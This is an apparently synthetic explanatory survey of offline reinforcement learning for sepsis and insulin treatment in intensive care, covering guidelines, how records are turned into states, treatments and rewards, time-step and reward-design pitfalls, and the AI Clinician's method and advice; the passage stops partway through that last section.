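# Learning treatment policies from intensive-care records while avoiding irrecoverable patient states

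## Sepsis treatment, hospital records and the basics of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule for making a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. Researchers have applied it to intensive-care records, mostly from patients with sepsis, to work out which treatment a patient should get at each point of the stay. Some want to recommend the best available treatment, while others want to warn doctors when a treatment is likely to make recovery impossible. In both cases, the program learns from what doctors did in the past and isn't allowed to try treatments on patients while it learns, which causes most of the field's difficulties.

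### Sepsis and its treatment

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by infection. Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, estimate that there are about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. In septic shock, the most dangerous form, the circulation also fails. Researchers usually identify it by low blood pressure that persists after fluids and a blood lactate above 2 mmol per litre (lactate builds up when tissues get too little oxygen).

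Doctors and researchers use the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score to measure how ill a patient is. It gives 0 to 4 points to each of six organ systems: lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. The total runs from 0 to 24, and higher is worse. In most of the research, a patient counts as having sepsis if they have a suspected infection and their score has risen from 0 to 2 or more.

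Treatment begins with antimicrobial drugs, ideally within an hour if the patient is in shock, and with dealing with the source of the infection, for instance by draining an abscess. Doctors must also keep blood flowing to the organs. In septic shock, the blood vessels widen and leak, so blood pressure drops. Intravenous fluid refills the vessels and gives the heart more to pump, but some of it leaks out again. The emergency-medicine podcast SGEM (2026) lists fluid in the lungs, swollen tissues and worse organ function as harms of giving too much. Vasopressors, such as norepinephrine, raise blood pressure by narrowing the vessels, without adding fluid. However, they can also reduce blood flow to the fingers or bowel, make the heart work harder and disturb its rhythm.

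Some evidence links both low and high fluid doses to harm. In a Zambian trial that Prescott and colleagues discuss, patients under a fluid-heavy protocol received a median of 3.5 litres in six hours, and 48.1% died in hospital. Patients under usual care received a median of 2.0 litres, and 33% died. In data from 612 US hospitals, patients who received around 4 litres died less often than those who received around 1.6 or 6.1 litres. The US comparison is weak because doctors tend to give the most fluid to the sickest patients.

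### What the 2026 guidelines leave open

The Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines are the main international guidance on all this. A panel of 69 people wrote the 2026 edition. They "recommend" a treatment when nearly every patient in the situation should get it, and "suggest" it when most patients would want it but a substantial proportion would not. The advice on fluids and blood pressure in SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines*, the official list of statements from the Society of Critical Care Medicine, consists mostly of suggestions:

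| Decision | The panel's advice | Certainty of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First fluid | Suggests at least 30 mL per kg of body weight within 3 hours | Low |
| Starting a vasopressor | Suggests fluid first, then a vasopressor if pressure stays low | Very low |
| Target for mean arterial pressure | Recommends 65 mm Hg; suggests 60–65 for patients aged 65 or older | Moderate; low |
| Fluid after the first 30 mL per kg | Suggests either a liberal or a restrictive strategy, depending on patient and hospital | Low |
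| Adding vasopressin, a second vasopressor | Suggests it when the norepinephrine dose keeps climbing | Moderate |
| After the acute phase | Suggests actively removing fluid | Very low |

Experts disagree even about the initial fluid dose. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's panel suggests *at least* 30 mL per kg, while the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, which co-funded the campaign's guidelines, suggests *up to* that amount in its own guidance. Panel members Azevedo, Myatra and Hammond concede in *Using the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines in Practice* (2026) that a fixed volume may ignore differences between patients and contribute to fluid overload.

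The panel does not specify a norepinephrine dose at which to add vasopressin. It reports that 85.1% of its members add the drug, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.3 micrograms per kg per minute, with the middle half of answers between 0.2 and 0.5. It also cites a reinforcement learning model whose policy would start vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20, whereas clinicians had started it at 0.37. The panel offers these figures as a description of practice and does not base its advice on them. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) has since reported that earlier vasopressin did not lower mortality.

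Five trials on the timing of vasopressors were still running when the panel finished its work, and one of them, ARISE FLUIDS, has now reported. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock to early vasopressors and little fluid, or to more fluid and later vasopressors, for up to 24 hours. The early vasopressor group received about 1.1 litres less fluid. In both groups, the median patient spent 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. By day 90, 16.4% of patients given early vasopressors had died, compared with 14.4% of those given more fluid (relative risk 1.14, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.54). Fluid in the lungs was rarer with early vasopressors (0.6% against 5.0%), but staff knew which treatment each patient was getting, which may have affected what they reported.

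Since neither strategy proved better, doctors still have to choose between them, and a program that chose well for each patient would be useful. The gains may be modest, though, because Peake and colleagues found no meaningful difference in effect by age, sex, lactate, severity, prior fluid or source of infection. Combining many measurements might reveal a pattern that single-variable subgroups miss, and doses after the first day could matter more. Still, anyone who claims that better dosing would save a large share of septic patients needs to explain the trial's result.

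### What an intensive-care record contains

In intensive care, monitors log heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation, the laboratory returns blood results, and nurses chart fluids in, urine out and the rate of every infusion. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, an early paper in the field, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) condensed this data into 48 numbers per patient for every four-hour window. The numbers included vital signs, 24 laboratory values, age, weight, the SOFA score, a coma score, urine output and whether a ventilator was in use. When a window held several readings of the same measurement, the researchers used the mean or the sum.

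The diagnosis has to be reconstructed from the records. Raghu and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis if they had a SOFA score of at least 2, an antibiotic prescription and a sample sent for culture. The sample had to be sent within 24 hours if the antibiotic came first, and the antibiotic had to be prescribed within 72 hours if the sample came first. They dated the onset of sepsis to whichever of the two came first. These criteria gave them 17,898 patients, of whom 2,315 (13%) died.

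Some of what a doctor sees never reaches such a dataset. The guideline panel lists mottled or ashen skin among the signs of unstable shock that doctors should look for in a physical examination, but none of the 48 numbers describes the skin. If a doctor starts a vasopressor because the patient looks grey, the dataset includes the drug but not the reason. Raghu and colleagues acknowledge that factors missing from their list could distort what the program learns.

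Most published work relies on three public databases, which hold records stripped of names and other identifying details:

- MIMIC-III (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) covers more than 40,000 patients who stayed in intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012.
- MIMIC-IV is its successor. It comes from the same hospital and starts in 2008, so the two overlap by several years. A policy that does well on both has not shown that it works in a second hospital.
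- The eICU Collaborative Research Database holds about 200,000 stays from 2014 and 2015 at 208 hospitals across the United States. It is the usual choice for checking whether a result from Boston holds elsewhere.

### One patient over three time steps

An example with fictitious numbers can illustrate the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. Suppose a woman with pneumonia and septic shock arrives in intensive care, and a doctor decides on her treatment at hours 0, 4 and 8.

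Her *state* is the summary of her condition at one time step that the doctor uses to choose a treatment. Here it consists of her mean arterial pressure, lactate and SOFA score. The *treatment* is what the doctor gives until the next step. The *reward* is a number that scores what happens next. In this example, it is −1 if her SOFA score rises and +1 if it falls, and at the end it is +10 if she survives or −10 if she dies. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step further away counts for nine tenths as much. The *return* is the discounted sum of all rewards from a given step onwards.

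| Time | State | Treatment | Reward that follows | Return from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Pressure 58, lactate 4.0, SOFA 8 | Fluid | −1 (SOFA rises to 9) | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 |
| Hour 4 | Pressure 60, lactate 4.4, SOFA 9 | Norepinephrine | +1 (SOFA falls to 7) | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |
| Hour 8 | Pressure 67, lactate 2.6, SOFA 7 | Same dose, no more fluid | +10 (she survives) | 10 |

Each return in the last column is the next reward plus γ times the return one step later, so the column is calculated from the bottom up. If γ were 0.5, her return from hour 0 would be only 2, and her survival would count for much less relative to the next change in her SOFA score.

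Real reward functions contain choices like these too. Raghu and colleagues gave +15 for survival and −15 for death, subtracted 0.125 for each point of increase in the SOFA score, and penalised rising lactate with a term that levels off at 2. Under their formula, a lactate rise of 1 mmol per litre lowers the reward by about 1.5, as much as a twelve-point rise in SOFA, and a doctor might well disagree with that weighting.

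A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the treatment to choose or the probability of choosing each treatment. "Keep the dose three times in four, otherwise give more fluid" is a policy for the hour-8 state. The states, the treatments, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, the rewards and γ make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and treatment, not on how the patient got there.

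One patient's return is partly luck, so a program needs averages. The *Q-function*, written Q(s, a), is the expected return of giving treatment a in state s and following a stated policy afterwards. If that later policy is the best possible one, Q obeys the *Bellman equation*:

Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ × (highest Q(s′, a′) over all treatments a′) ]

Here r is the reward that follows and s′ is the next state. The average runs over everything that might happen after treatment a. With the equation one can work backwards through the woman's case:

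- **Hour 8.** Suppose nine in ten patients in her state survive if the doctor keeps the dose. Then Q = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. If only seven in ten survive with more fluid, Q for fluid is 4. The best choice is worth 8.
- **Hour 4.** Norepinephrine brings three in four patients to that hour-8 state, with a reward of +1. The others get worse (−1) and reach a state where even the best treatment is worth −4. So Q = 0.75 × (1 + 0.9 × 8) + 0.25 × (−1 + 0.9 × (−4)) = 5.0. If more fluid works only half the time, the same sum gives 1.8.
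- **Hour 0.** Say that after fluid half the patients improve (+1) to a state worth 8, and half end up where she was at hour 4 (−1, worth 5). Q is then 5.85. If starting with norepinephrine helps only 40% of patients, its Q is 5.38.

Fluid comes out ahead at hour 0 by about half a point, a gap that would take a great many patients to detect.

These values depend on the policy followed afterwards. If the doctors at hour 8 keep the dose only three times in four and otherwise give fluid, the value of that state falls from 8 to 7, and Q for norepinephrine at hour 4 falls from 5.0 to about 4.3. Q falls because the later care is worse, even though the drug has the same effect.

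In practice nobody knows the probabilities in these sums, so a common method, Q-learning, does without them. It goes through many observed steps, each consisting of a state s, a treatment a, a reward r and a next state. After each step, it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) a little towards r plus γ times the highest current estimate for the next state. Researchers chose reinforcement learning over ordinary prediction because a program trained to predict what doctors do would copy their mistakes. Raghu and colleagues also point out that medicine has no agreed standard of a good sepsis strategy to copy, whereas learning from rewards can in principle lead to a policy better than that of any doctor in the data.

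### Learning from fixed records

Reinforcement learning had its early successes in games, where a program can learn by trial and error. In a hospital, trial and error would mean giving patients treatments that their doctors believe to be worse, to see what happens. Law and ethics rule that out in most clinical settings. The alternative is *offline reinforcement learning*, which means learning a policy from a fixed set of records without being able to try treatments.

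Learning from fixed records is harder than learning from less data of the same kind, because the program can't test its advice. Suppose the records include 400 patients in the hour-8 state, and only three of them received more fluid. The true survival rate with fluid is 70%, so there is about a one-in-three chance that all three lived. If they did, the estimated Q for fluid is 10, higher than the 8 for keeping the dose, and the program advises fluid. A program that could act on this advice would soon observe some of those patients dying and correct its estimate, but with fixed records the error remains. The error also affects earlier decisions, because the Bellman equation uses the highest estimate at hour 8 to calculate the values at hour 4, which raises the estimate for norepinephrine from 5.0 to 6.35. Taking the maximum systematically favours treatments whose estimates happen to be too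 high, and those are often the ones doctors rarely chose.

Raghu and colleagues seem to have had this problem with the sickest patients, those with SOFA scores above 15. They had few records of such patients, and the learned policy differed from the doctors' there. They advised against relying on it for these patients, who are also the ones a doctor might most want help with.

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) draw the stronger conclusion that estimates of optimal treatment from hospital records are largely unreliable, because finding the best policy reliably takes exhaustive trial and error.

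A program that learns a game by trial and error only loses games when it makes mistakes, but learning this way on a ward would kill patients. The decisive mistake may come hours before a patient's death. Fatemi and colleagues define a dead-end state as one from which death is certain whatever treatment the patient gets afterwards. Better advice can't save a patient who is already in such a state, so a warning has to come while there is still a treatment that avoids it.

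The best-known attempt to recommend treatment is the AI Clinician, a system that learned fluid and vasopressor doses for sepsis from intensive-care records. To call one dose the best, its developers need to estimate reasonably well how every alternative would have turned out, including those that doctors hardly ever tried. Fatemi and colleagues chose instead to warn against dangerous treatments because they think this requires less information from the data. If patients in a certain state usually did badly after a treatment, the records may be enough to advise against it, even if nobody can tell which treatment would have been best.

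The advantage is real but smaller than it first looks. Suppose 60 patients in one state received a drug and 55 of them died. The drug may have made their deaths unavoidable, they may already have been beyond saving, or their doctors may have reserved the drug for hopeless cases. The claim that a treatment made recovery impossible also implies that nothing given later would have worked, which is again a claim about treatments the patients never received.

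## Turning patient records into a decision problem

To recommend treatments or warn against them, researchers first have to convert each patient's record into states, treatments and rewards. Most have copied their method from a few early papers. These choices deserve more attention than they usually get, because researchers tend to train and judge a policy on the same processed data, so a processing mistake can make a bad policy look good.

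### Which patients to include

The cohort is usually adults in intensive care who meet the current definition of sepsis, followed for about three days around its onset. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) used the first intensive-care stay of each hospital admission, from up to 28 hours before onset to 52 hours after it. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) used the last stay, from 24 hours before onset to 48 hours after it, provided the stay lasted between 12 hours and 21 days and had a discharge summary.

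Such rules change which patients the policy is for. Sun and Tang dropped every record shorter than eight hours so that they could compare time steps of up to that length, and they concede that this may have biased the selection. Their data therefore exclude a patient who dies six hours after arriving, though a doctor might want help treating that patient. Mortality was 5.9% in their cohort of 18,377 stays, compared with 13% in the cohort that Raghu and colleagues drew from the same database. Part of the gap may come from differences in when the studies counted a patient as a survivor. The rules of Tan and colleagues have a different problem, because nobody knows on admission whether a stay will last 12 hours or whether it will be the patient's last. A hospital therefore couldn't restrict the policy to patients like those in the training data.

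Researchers also date the onset of sepsis only in hindsight. Starting the record a day before onset captures the run-up to sepsis, but clinicians using the system at the bedside wouldn't know that sepsis was coming. Tan and colleagues' 48 state variables include the time since sepsis began. Unless that entry stays blank until the diagnosis, it gives the program information that wouldn't yet be available during care.

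A shared cohort lets researchers compare methods on the same patients. *MIMIC-Sepsis* (2025) provides one, along with a published procedure for building it, and gives the timing of fluids, vasopressors, antibiotics and ventilation relative to sepsis onset.

### How long a time step should be

Most studies divide patient records into four-hour steps, a convention that comes from the AI Clinician. Of 13 sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list, ten used only four-hour steps, two used one-hour steps and one tried both. The choice is reasonable because a longer window is more likely to contain a new measurement of each variable. However, a patient can go into shock and come out of it within four hours, and doctors adjust norepinephrine much more often than that.

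Sun and Tang trained policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients, then converted the doses so they could test each policy on data divided into steps of the other lengths. They scored policies on a scale where 100 means everyone survives and the doctors' result was about 94.1. On one-hour data, the policies in their main set scored 95.8 (trained with one-hour steps), 96.3 (two-hour) and 93.3 (eight-hour). The four-hour policy scored 97.6, but that estimate was based on too few patients to meet their cutoff. On four-hour data, all four scores were between 94.4 and 94.9.

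They conclude that shorter steps did best overall, but the evidence is thin because the confidence intervals overlap and the scores are estimates from records. Shorter steps also make those estimates less reliable. Each extra decision is another chance for the policy to differ from what the doctors did, which leaves fewer patients whose care resembles the policy's advice. The test set had about 2,750 stays, but the one-hour policy's effective sample size (the number of equally weighted patients that would carry as much information) was only 48 on one-hour data and 163 on four-hour data.

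Changing the step length can also change the learning objective. Sun and Tang set the discount factor to 0.99 per step during learning, whatever the step length. An 80-hour record has 20 four-hour steps or 80 one-hour steps, so at the first step, survival at the end is worth 83% of its full value with four-hour steps and 45% with one-hour steps. To keep the objective the same, the one-hour version would need a discount factor of about 0.9975.

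### How a drug's effect can end up in the state before it

A fictitious patient shows a worse problem with windows. Her mean arterial pressure averages 72 between 04:00 and 08:00, then drops to 54 at 08:00 and 56 at 09:00. Her doctor starts norepinephrine at 09:15, and the drug raises her pressure to 68 at 10:00 and 70 at 11:00. The average for this second window is 62, which combines readings from before and after the treatment.

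| How the record is cut | State | Treatment | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 56 | Norepinephrine | 68, then 70 |
| State and treatment from the same window | 62 | Norepinephrine | About 71 |
| State from the window before the treatment | 72 | Norepinephrine | 62 |

If researchers take the state and the treatment from the same window, the doctor appears to have started the drug at a pressure of 62, even though half of the readings in that average came after it. Suppose another patient also starts the drug at 55 but doesn't respond, so his average stays at 55. Patients who respond are then recorded at 62, and those recorded at 55 are mostly the ones in whom the drug failed. The program learns that patients with a pressure of 55 do badly on norepinephrine, even though patients at that pressure need it.

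Tang and colleagues examine this misalignment in sepsis data in *Off by a beat* (2026). The remedy is to build the state only from measurements in the window before the treatment, as Sun and Tang do, so that the state cannot include any effect of the treatment. However, the fall in pressure that made the doctor act can then end up in the *next* state. In the last row of the table, this makes the drug appear to have lowered the patient's pressure from 72 to 62.

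Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often this reversal happens. Among 12,238 MIMIC-IV patients on insulin infusions, they found every case in which a high glucose reading preceded an increase in insulin, or a low one preceded a cut. With state and treatment in successive windows, the order of cause and effect was reversed in more than 70% of these pairs, and the share grew with window length. This is about what one would expect, because the median response to high glucose came after 14 minutes, and two events that far apart fall into the same one-hour window about 77% of the time and the same four-hour window about 94%. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose.

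Frost and colleagues tested how dividing records into fixed time steps affects a learned policy, using 30 virtual patients in a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. A competent but imperfect program chose the insulin doses, which it could change at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. The researchers kept one copy of the resulting records unchanged, divided another into 10-minute steps, and averaged others over two or four hours. They trained three algorithms on each version 50 times and tested the resulting policies on simulated patients.

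The two reinforcement learning algorithms clearly beat the simulated doctor when they learned from the original timings. Every algorithm did worse than the simulated doctor when it learned from four-hour averages, and up to 60% worse than when it learned from the original data. Fitted Q-evaluation, a standard way of estimating a policy's value from records, didn't reveal the problem, because it predicted returns on the averaged data that were 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved.

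The 60% figure should not be applied to sepsis. Glucose responds quickly to insulin, the simulated state had only four variables, and the intervals were random, whereas real doctors check patients more often when they are getting worse. The four-hour policies were also never tested making decisions every four hours, so the loss reflects both the bad data and the unfamiliar timing. The failed evaluation is a concern for medical readers of sepsis studies too, because any evaluation on averaged data includes the distortions that averaging introduced.

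The alternative is to keep the real intervals. In a *semi-Markov* decision process, the time between decisions can vary, and the program discounts future value by elapsed time instead of by the number of steps. If a decision lasts Δt minutes, the program multiplies the value of the next state by γ^Δt. With γ = 0.999 per minute, this factor is 0.94 after an hour and 0.79 after four. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* describes how to make this change to nearly any method that learns a Q-function from fixed records. Of 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 had resampled their data and only one modelled irregular decision times explicitly.

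### What goes into the state

Researchers commonly represent a patient's state as a list of measurements averaged over a time window, as Raghu and colleagues did. Such a list may not satisfy the Markov assumption. For example, two patients can both have a lactate of 3 but need different care because one is recovering from 6 and the other is climbing from 1.5.

Sun and Tang therefore built the state from the patient's history. A recurrent neural network processed the patient's windows and treatments one at a time, in order, and kept a running summary of 128 numbers. They trained it to reproduce the current measurements from the summary and to predict the next ones, given the treatment. However, a summary that predicts heart rate well can still lose a detail that matters for choosing a drug.

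*What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) works out which details a summary must keep when there is a single decision. Suppose the state contains only the current lactate, so it does not distinguish between the two patients above. Half of all patients have rising lactate and half have falling lactate. With a vasopressor, 50% of the rising group and 90% of the falling group survive, so a policy of treating everyone would save 70%. But doctors gave the drug to 80% of the rising group and only 20% of the falling group, so survival among treated patients in the merged data is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%.

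More records of the same kind would only give the wrong answer, 58%, with greater precision. Lee and colleagues prove that a summary is safe for evaluating a policy exactly when one ratio is the same for all the histories that it merges: the policy's probability of choosing a treatment, divided by the doctors' probability. In the example, the ratio is 1/0.8 = 1.25 for rising patients and 1/0.2 = 5 for falling ones. This loss is avoidable, because the earlier lactate values were in the record until someone threw them away. (Reasons for treatment that nobody recorded are a separate problem.)

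Many values are also missing. Measuring lactate, for example, requires a blood sample, which may not be taken for half a day. Researchers usually carry the last value forward, so a patient's "current" lactate can be 12 hours old. Tan and colleagues add the time since each variable was last measured, so the program can give less weight to old values. The program can also use these times to infer how worried doctors were, since they order lactate more often for patients who look ill. That may help in the same hospital but mislead in another with different ordering habits.

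*Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) represents the patient's state as a list of up to 400 events from the past seven days, without grouping them into time windows or filling in missing values. Each entry contains a code for what was measured or given, the value, and the number of minutes before the decision. An old lactate measurement therefore appears with its age, but the program needs a more complicated network to use such a list.

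### Grouping doses and dealing with charting errors

The usual scheme has five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, which gives 25 possible treatments. With four-hour steps, the boundaries that Sun and Tang use come to:

| Level | Fluid over four hours | Highest vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | Under 500 mL | Under 0.08 |
| 2 | 500 to 999 mL | 0.08 to 0.19 |
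| 3 | 1,000 to 1,999 mL | 0.20 to 0.44 |
| 4 | 2,000 mL or more | 0.45 or more |

Grouping gives the program more patients per treatment, but it counts different treatments as the same one. A patient who had a dose of 0.3 for ten minutes and one who had it for four hours are both at level 3, and level 4 has no upper limit. Tan and colleagues instead set the boundaries from the distribution of doses in their data. This spreads patients more evenly, but "level 3" may then be a different dose in another hospital. They also convert five vasopressors into equivalent doses of norepinephrine. Clinicians can't use a policy learned from such data to decide when to add vasopressin, which is one of the questions the 2026 guidelines leave open.

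*Position* (2024), a critique of this research, points out that some researchers predict an exact dose instead. This avoids arbitrary boundaries between dose ranges, but makes it easier for the program to recommend a dose for which it has almost no data.

All of this assumes that the recorded treatment is the one the patient got. In an emergency, a nurse may start a drug and chart it 20 minutes later. That delay puts the drug in the wrong window about 8% of the time with four-hour windows and 33% of the time with one-hour windows, which is a reason to check how punctual the charting was before shortening the windows.

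Bian, Zhou and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Unseen*, propose a correction that uses the next state as a clue. Suppose that half the patients in some state get a vasopressor and that 10% of chart entries are wrong. Blood pressure jumps in 60% of those who get the drug and in 5% of those who don't. One patient's chart has no vasopressor, but her pressure jumped. The probability that she got the drug is

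(0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.57.

So she should count as 57% treated and 43% untreated. Nobody knows the error rate or the drug's effect in advance, so the method starts by guessing these probabilities and uses them to estimate the error rate, the effects and the doctors' habits. It then recalculates the probabilities from those estimates and the reward, and repeats the process until they stop changing. Bian and colleagues then build an estimate of a policy's value that stays correct even if some of these components are wrong. They apply it to sepsis records from MIMIC-III and to simulations in which 5% to 30% of treatments are misrecorded.

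The method allows charting to be worse for sicker patients, provided that the state captures how sick they are. It assumes that, among patients with the same state and the same true treatment, charting errors are unrelated to the next state. This could easily fail on a ward. If a patient collapses in a way that the state doesn't capture, the nurse charts late and the next state is worse. The next state must also come from after the treatment, so a badly chosen time window would make it a poor clue to the true treatment.

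### What to reward

The simplest reward depends only on survival. The AI Clinician based its reward on death within 90 days, while Sun and Tang gave 100 points for survival and zero otherwise. Patients care about survival, but the program receives only one reward per patient, after as many as 20 four-hour decisions, and has to work out which decisions affected the outcome. Survival alone also gives the same score to a patient who recovers fully and one who leaves on permanent dialysis.

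Researchers add interim rewards, such as points for a fall in lactate or SOFA score, so that the program gets feedback sooner. The program will then trade survival against these interim signs at a rate set by the relative sizes of the rewards. Suppose 80% of patients survive with treatment A and 76% with treatment B. If survival earns +15 and death −15, as in the reward of Raghu and colleagues, A's advantage is worth 0.04 × 30 = 1.2 points. If B lowers lactate a little faster and earns an extra 0.25 points at each of six steps, those points total 1.5. The program therefore chooses B, even though four more patients in every hundred die.

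The lactate term in that reward has an odder flaw. It gives as many points for a fall as it takes away for an equal rise, but it levels off at 2, so one large rise can lose fewer points than several smaller falls gain. If lactate jumps by 4 in one step, the patient loses 2 points. If it then falls by 1 in each of the next four steps, she gains about 6. Her lactate is back where it began, but before discounting she has about 4 more points than if it had never moved, as much as she would gain from an increase of almost 14 percentage points in her chance of survival. The SOFA term doesn't level off, so its rises and falls cancel out.

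*ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read such studies, finds a similar weakness in OVISS, the model whose advice on vasopressin the guideline panel cited. OVISS subtracts 20 points for a death and adds 1 each time the norepinephrine dose goes down, so twenty reductions would offset a death. The guide warns that these small rewards can add up and dominate the policy. Vasopressin raises blood pressure by itself, so doctors can often reduce the norepinephrine after starting it. The reward may therefore favour vasopressin even if the patient is no better off.

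A third approach is to learn the reward. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. Their inputs are factors linked to mortality and indicators from treatment guidelines. Classical versions of this method assume that doctors already act almost optimally, which is hard to reconcile with the goal of improving on their decisions.

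Tan and colleagues use discharge summaries instead. A language model scores each patient's course from 1 (death after a rapid or possibly preventable decline) to 5 (survival with a good recovery). The researchers then pair patients with different scores and train a network to give a reward at every step, so that the better course has the higher total. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the basic model says that the first course is preferred with probability

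exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Pairs get more weight when their scores are further apart and when the summaries are more relevant to sepsis. The resulting policies were associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock, while mortality was about the same as with outcome-based rewards.

This distinguishes between survivors, which a survival reward can't do. But doctors write the summary after they know the outcome, and it may reflect their view of the case as much as the patient's interests. The scale also contains value judgements. It gives a 2 to patients who die after a long, largely irreversible illness, so it ranks a slow death above a fast one, and some families would disagree with that. For a system that will influence treatment, survival seems the safest main reward, with any interim terms too small to outweigh it.

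### Insulin4RL, a dataset built around real decisions

Frost and Harris's Insulin4RL dataset preserves the timing of real decisions. It contains 376,310 decisions about insulin infusions for 12,209 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV. *MIMIC-Sepsis* comes from the same database but keeps the four-hour windows.

Each blood glucose check counts as a decision, since that is when a clinician would want advice. The researchers look at the insulin rate from 5 minutes before the check until 30 minutes after it, or until 5 minutes before the next check if that comes sooner. They label the decision as stopping the infusion, changing its rate by more than 0.25 units per hour, or keeping it the same. The last label matters because hospital records rarely contain an entry for deciding to do nothing, and a program trained only on dose changes would never learn when to keep the rate the same.

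Each decision comes with the time until the next one, the glucose readings before and after, and whether the patient was alive 1, 3, 7, 14 and 28 days later, so others can choose their own reward. In their experiments, Frost and Harris reward only the next glucose level, which is again a measurement rather than a patient outcome. They found that training with the real intervals between decisions produced different policies from training without them, but they compared the policies using only estimates from the records.

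Insulin is an easy case for this design because a glucose check is an obvious decision point. In septic shock, monitors show blood pressure continuously, and the record doesn't show when a doctor looked at it and decided to change nothing. Researchers could use new lactate results or nurses' hourly checks as decision points in a sepsis dataset, but either would miss some decisions.

### Checks that reveal a badly framed problem

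Most of these mistakes leave traces that researchers can look for before they train anything:

- Take a few dozen treatment changes and compare the time of each with the times of all the measurements in the state. Any measurement from after the change is a leak. Then count how often the reading that prompted the change fell into the same window as the treatment.
- See whether drugs do in the processed data what they do in patients. If blood pressure tends to fall after doctors start norepinephrine, either the windows are misaligned or the patients who got the drug were already getting worse.
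- Count the patients lost to each exclusion, and how many of them died. Ask whether a doctor could apply the same exclusions on the day of admission.
- Work out the total reward for every patient in the records and sort the list. If some who died rank above some who survived, the interim rewards are too large, or someone has to defend that ranking.
- Train a model to predict what the doctors did. Frost and Harris's model gave a higher score to a decision to stop insulin than to some other decision 94% of the time. Poor predictions suggest that the state leaves out something doctors used, while nearly perfect ones suggest that the treatment has leaked into it.
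- Change the step length, the dose boundaries and the reward one at a time, and train again. According to Sun and Tang, an earlier group found that moving from four-hour to one-hour steps significantly altered the policy. If the advice for the same patient depends on choices like that, a doctor has little reason to follow it.

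## Learning a policy from fixed records

Once researchers have turned the records into states, treatments and rewards, a program can learn a policy from them. The usual starting point is the AI Clinician, which a team from Imperial College London and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2018. Its method is simple enough to follow by hand, and much of the later work tries to fix the approach's weakness in valuing treatments that doctors rarely gave.

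### How the AI Clinician learned

The team used 17,083 sepsis admissions from MIMIC-III, 80% for training and the rest for choosing between versions of the model. They tested the chosen version on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive-care units. The training had five steps:

1. A clustering algorithm sorted the four-hour windows of patients' stays into 750 groups with similar values on 48 variables. Each group became a state, and two more states stood for death and discharge.
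2. The team grouped the doses into the usual 25 treatments, from five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor.
3. For each state and treatment, they counted where patients were four hours later. If 40 patients in a state got a certain treatment and 10 of them moved to state 305, the estimated probability of that move was 0.25. They only let the program choose treatments that doctors had given fairly often, and they dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
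4. Patients who survived earned +100 at the end of the record, and patients who died earned −100. The discount factor was 0.99 per step.
5. The program then ran *policy iteration*. It started from a random policy, calculated the value of every state under that policy, switched each state to the treatment with the highest Q, and repeated this until nothing changed.

The value of a state in step 5 is

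V(s) = sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, π(s)) × [R(s′) + γ × V(s′)],

where π(s) is the treatment that the policy gives in state s, P is the probability from step 3 and R is the reward from step 4.

Policy iteration finds the best policy for a given set of probabilities, so any bad advice must come from the probabilities or from how the team framed the problem. The probabilities are estimated from little data. The 750 states and 25 treatments make 18,750 combinations, and the 13,666 training admissions had at most 18 windows each, so each combination occurred at most about 13 times on average. Most must have occurred less often, since doctors use a few treatments far more than the others.

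The highest fluid level began at 530 mL over four hours, so 600 mL and three litres counted as the same treatment. The team also excluded patients whose doctors seemed to have withdrawn treatment, since those decisions no longer aimed at survival. These were patients who had been on vasopressors, came off them at the end of the record, and died within 24 hours. Patients who came off vasopressors at the same point but survived remained in the data, which may make stopping vasopressors look safer than it is.

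### What the AI Clinician advised

The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients in the test hospitals received vasopressors 17% of the time, and the learned policy would have given them 30% of the time. When the doctors' vasopressor dose differed from the recommended dose, it was lower in 75% of cases. Among patients who received less than recommended, the median shortfall was 0.13 micrograms per kg per minute, a substantial dose.

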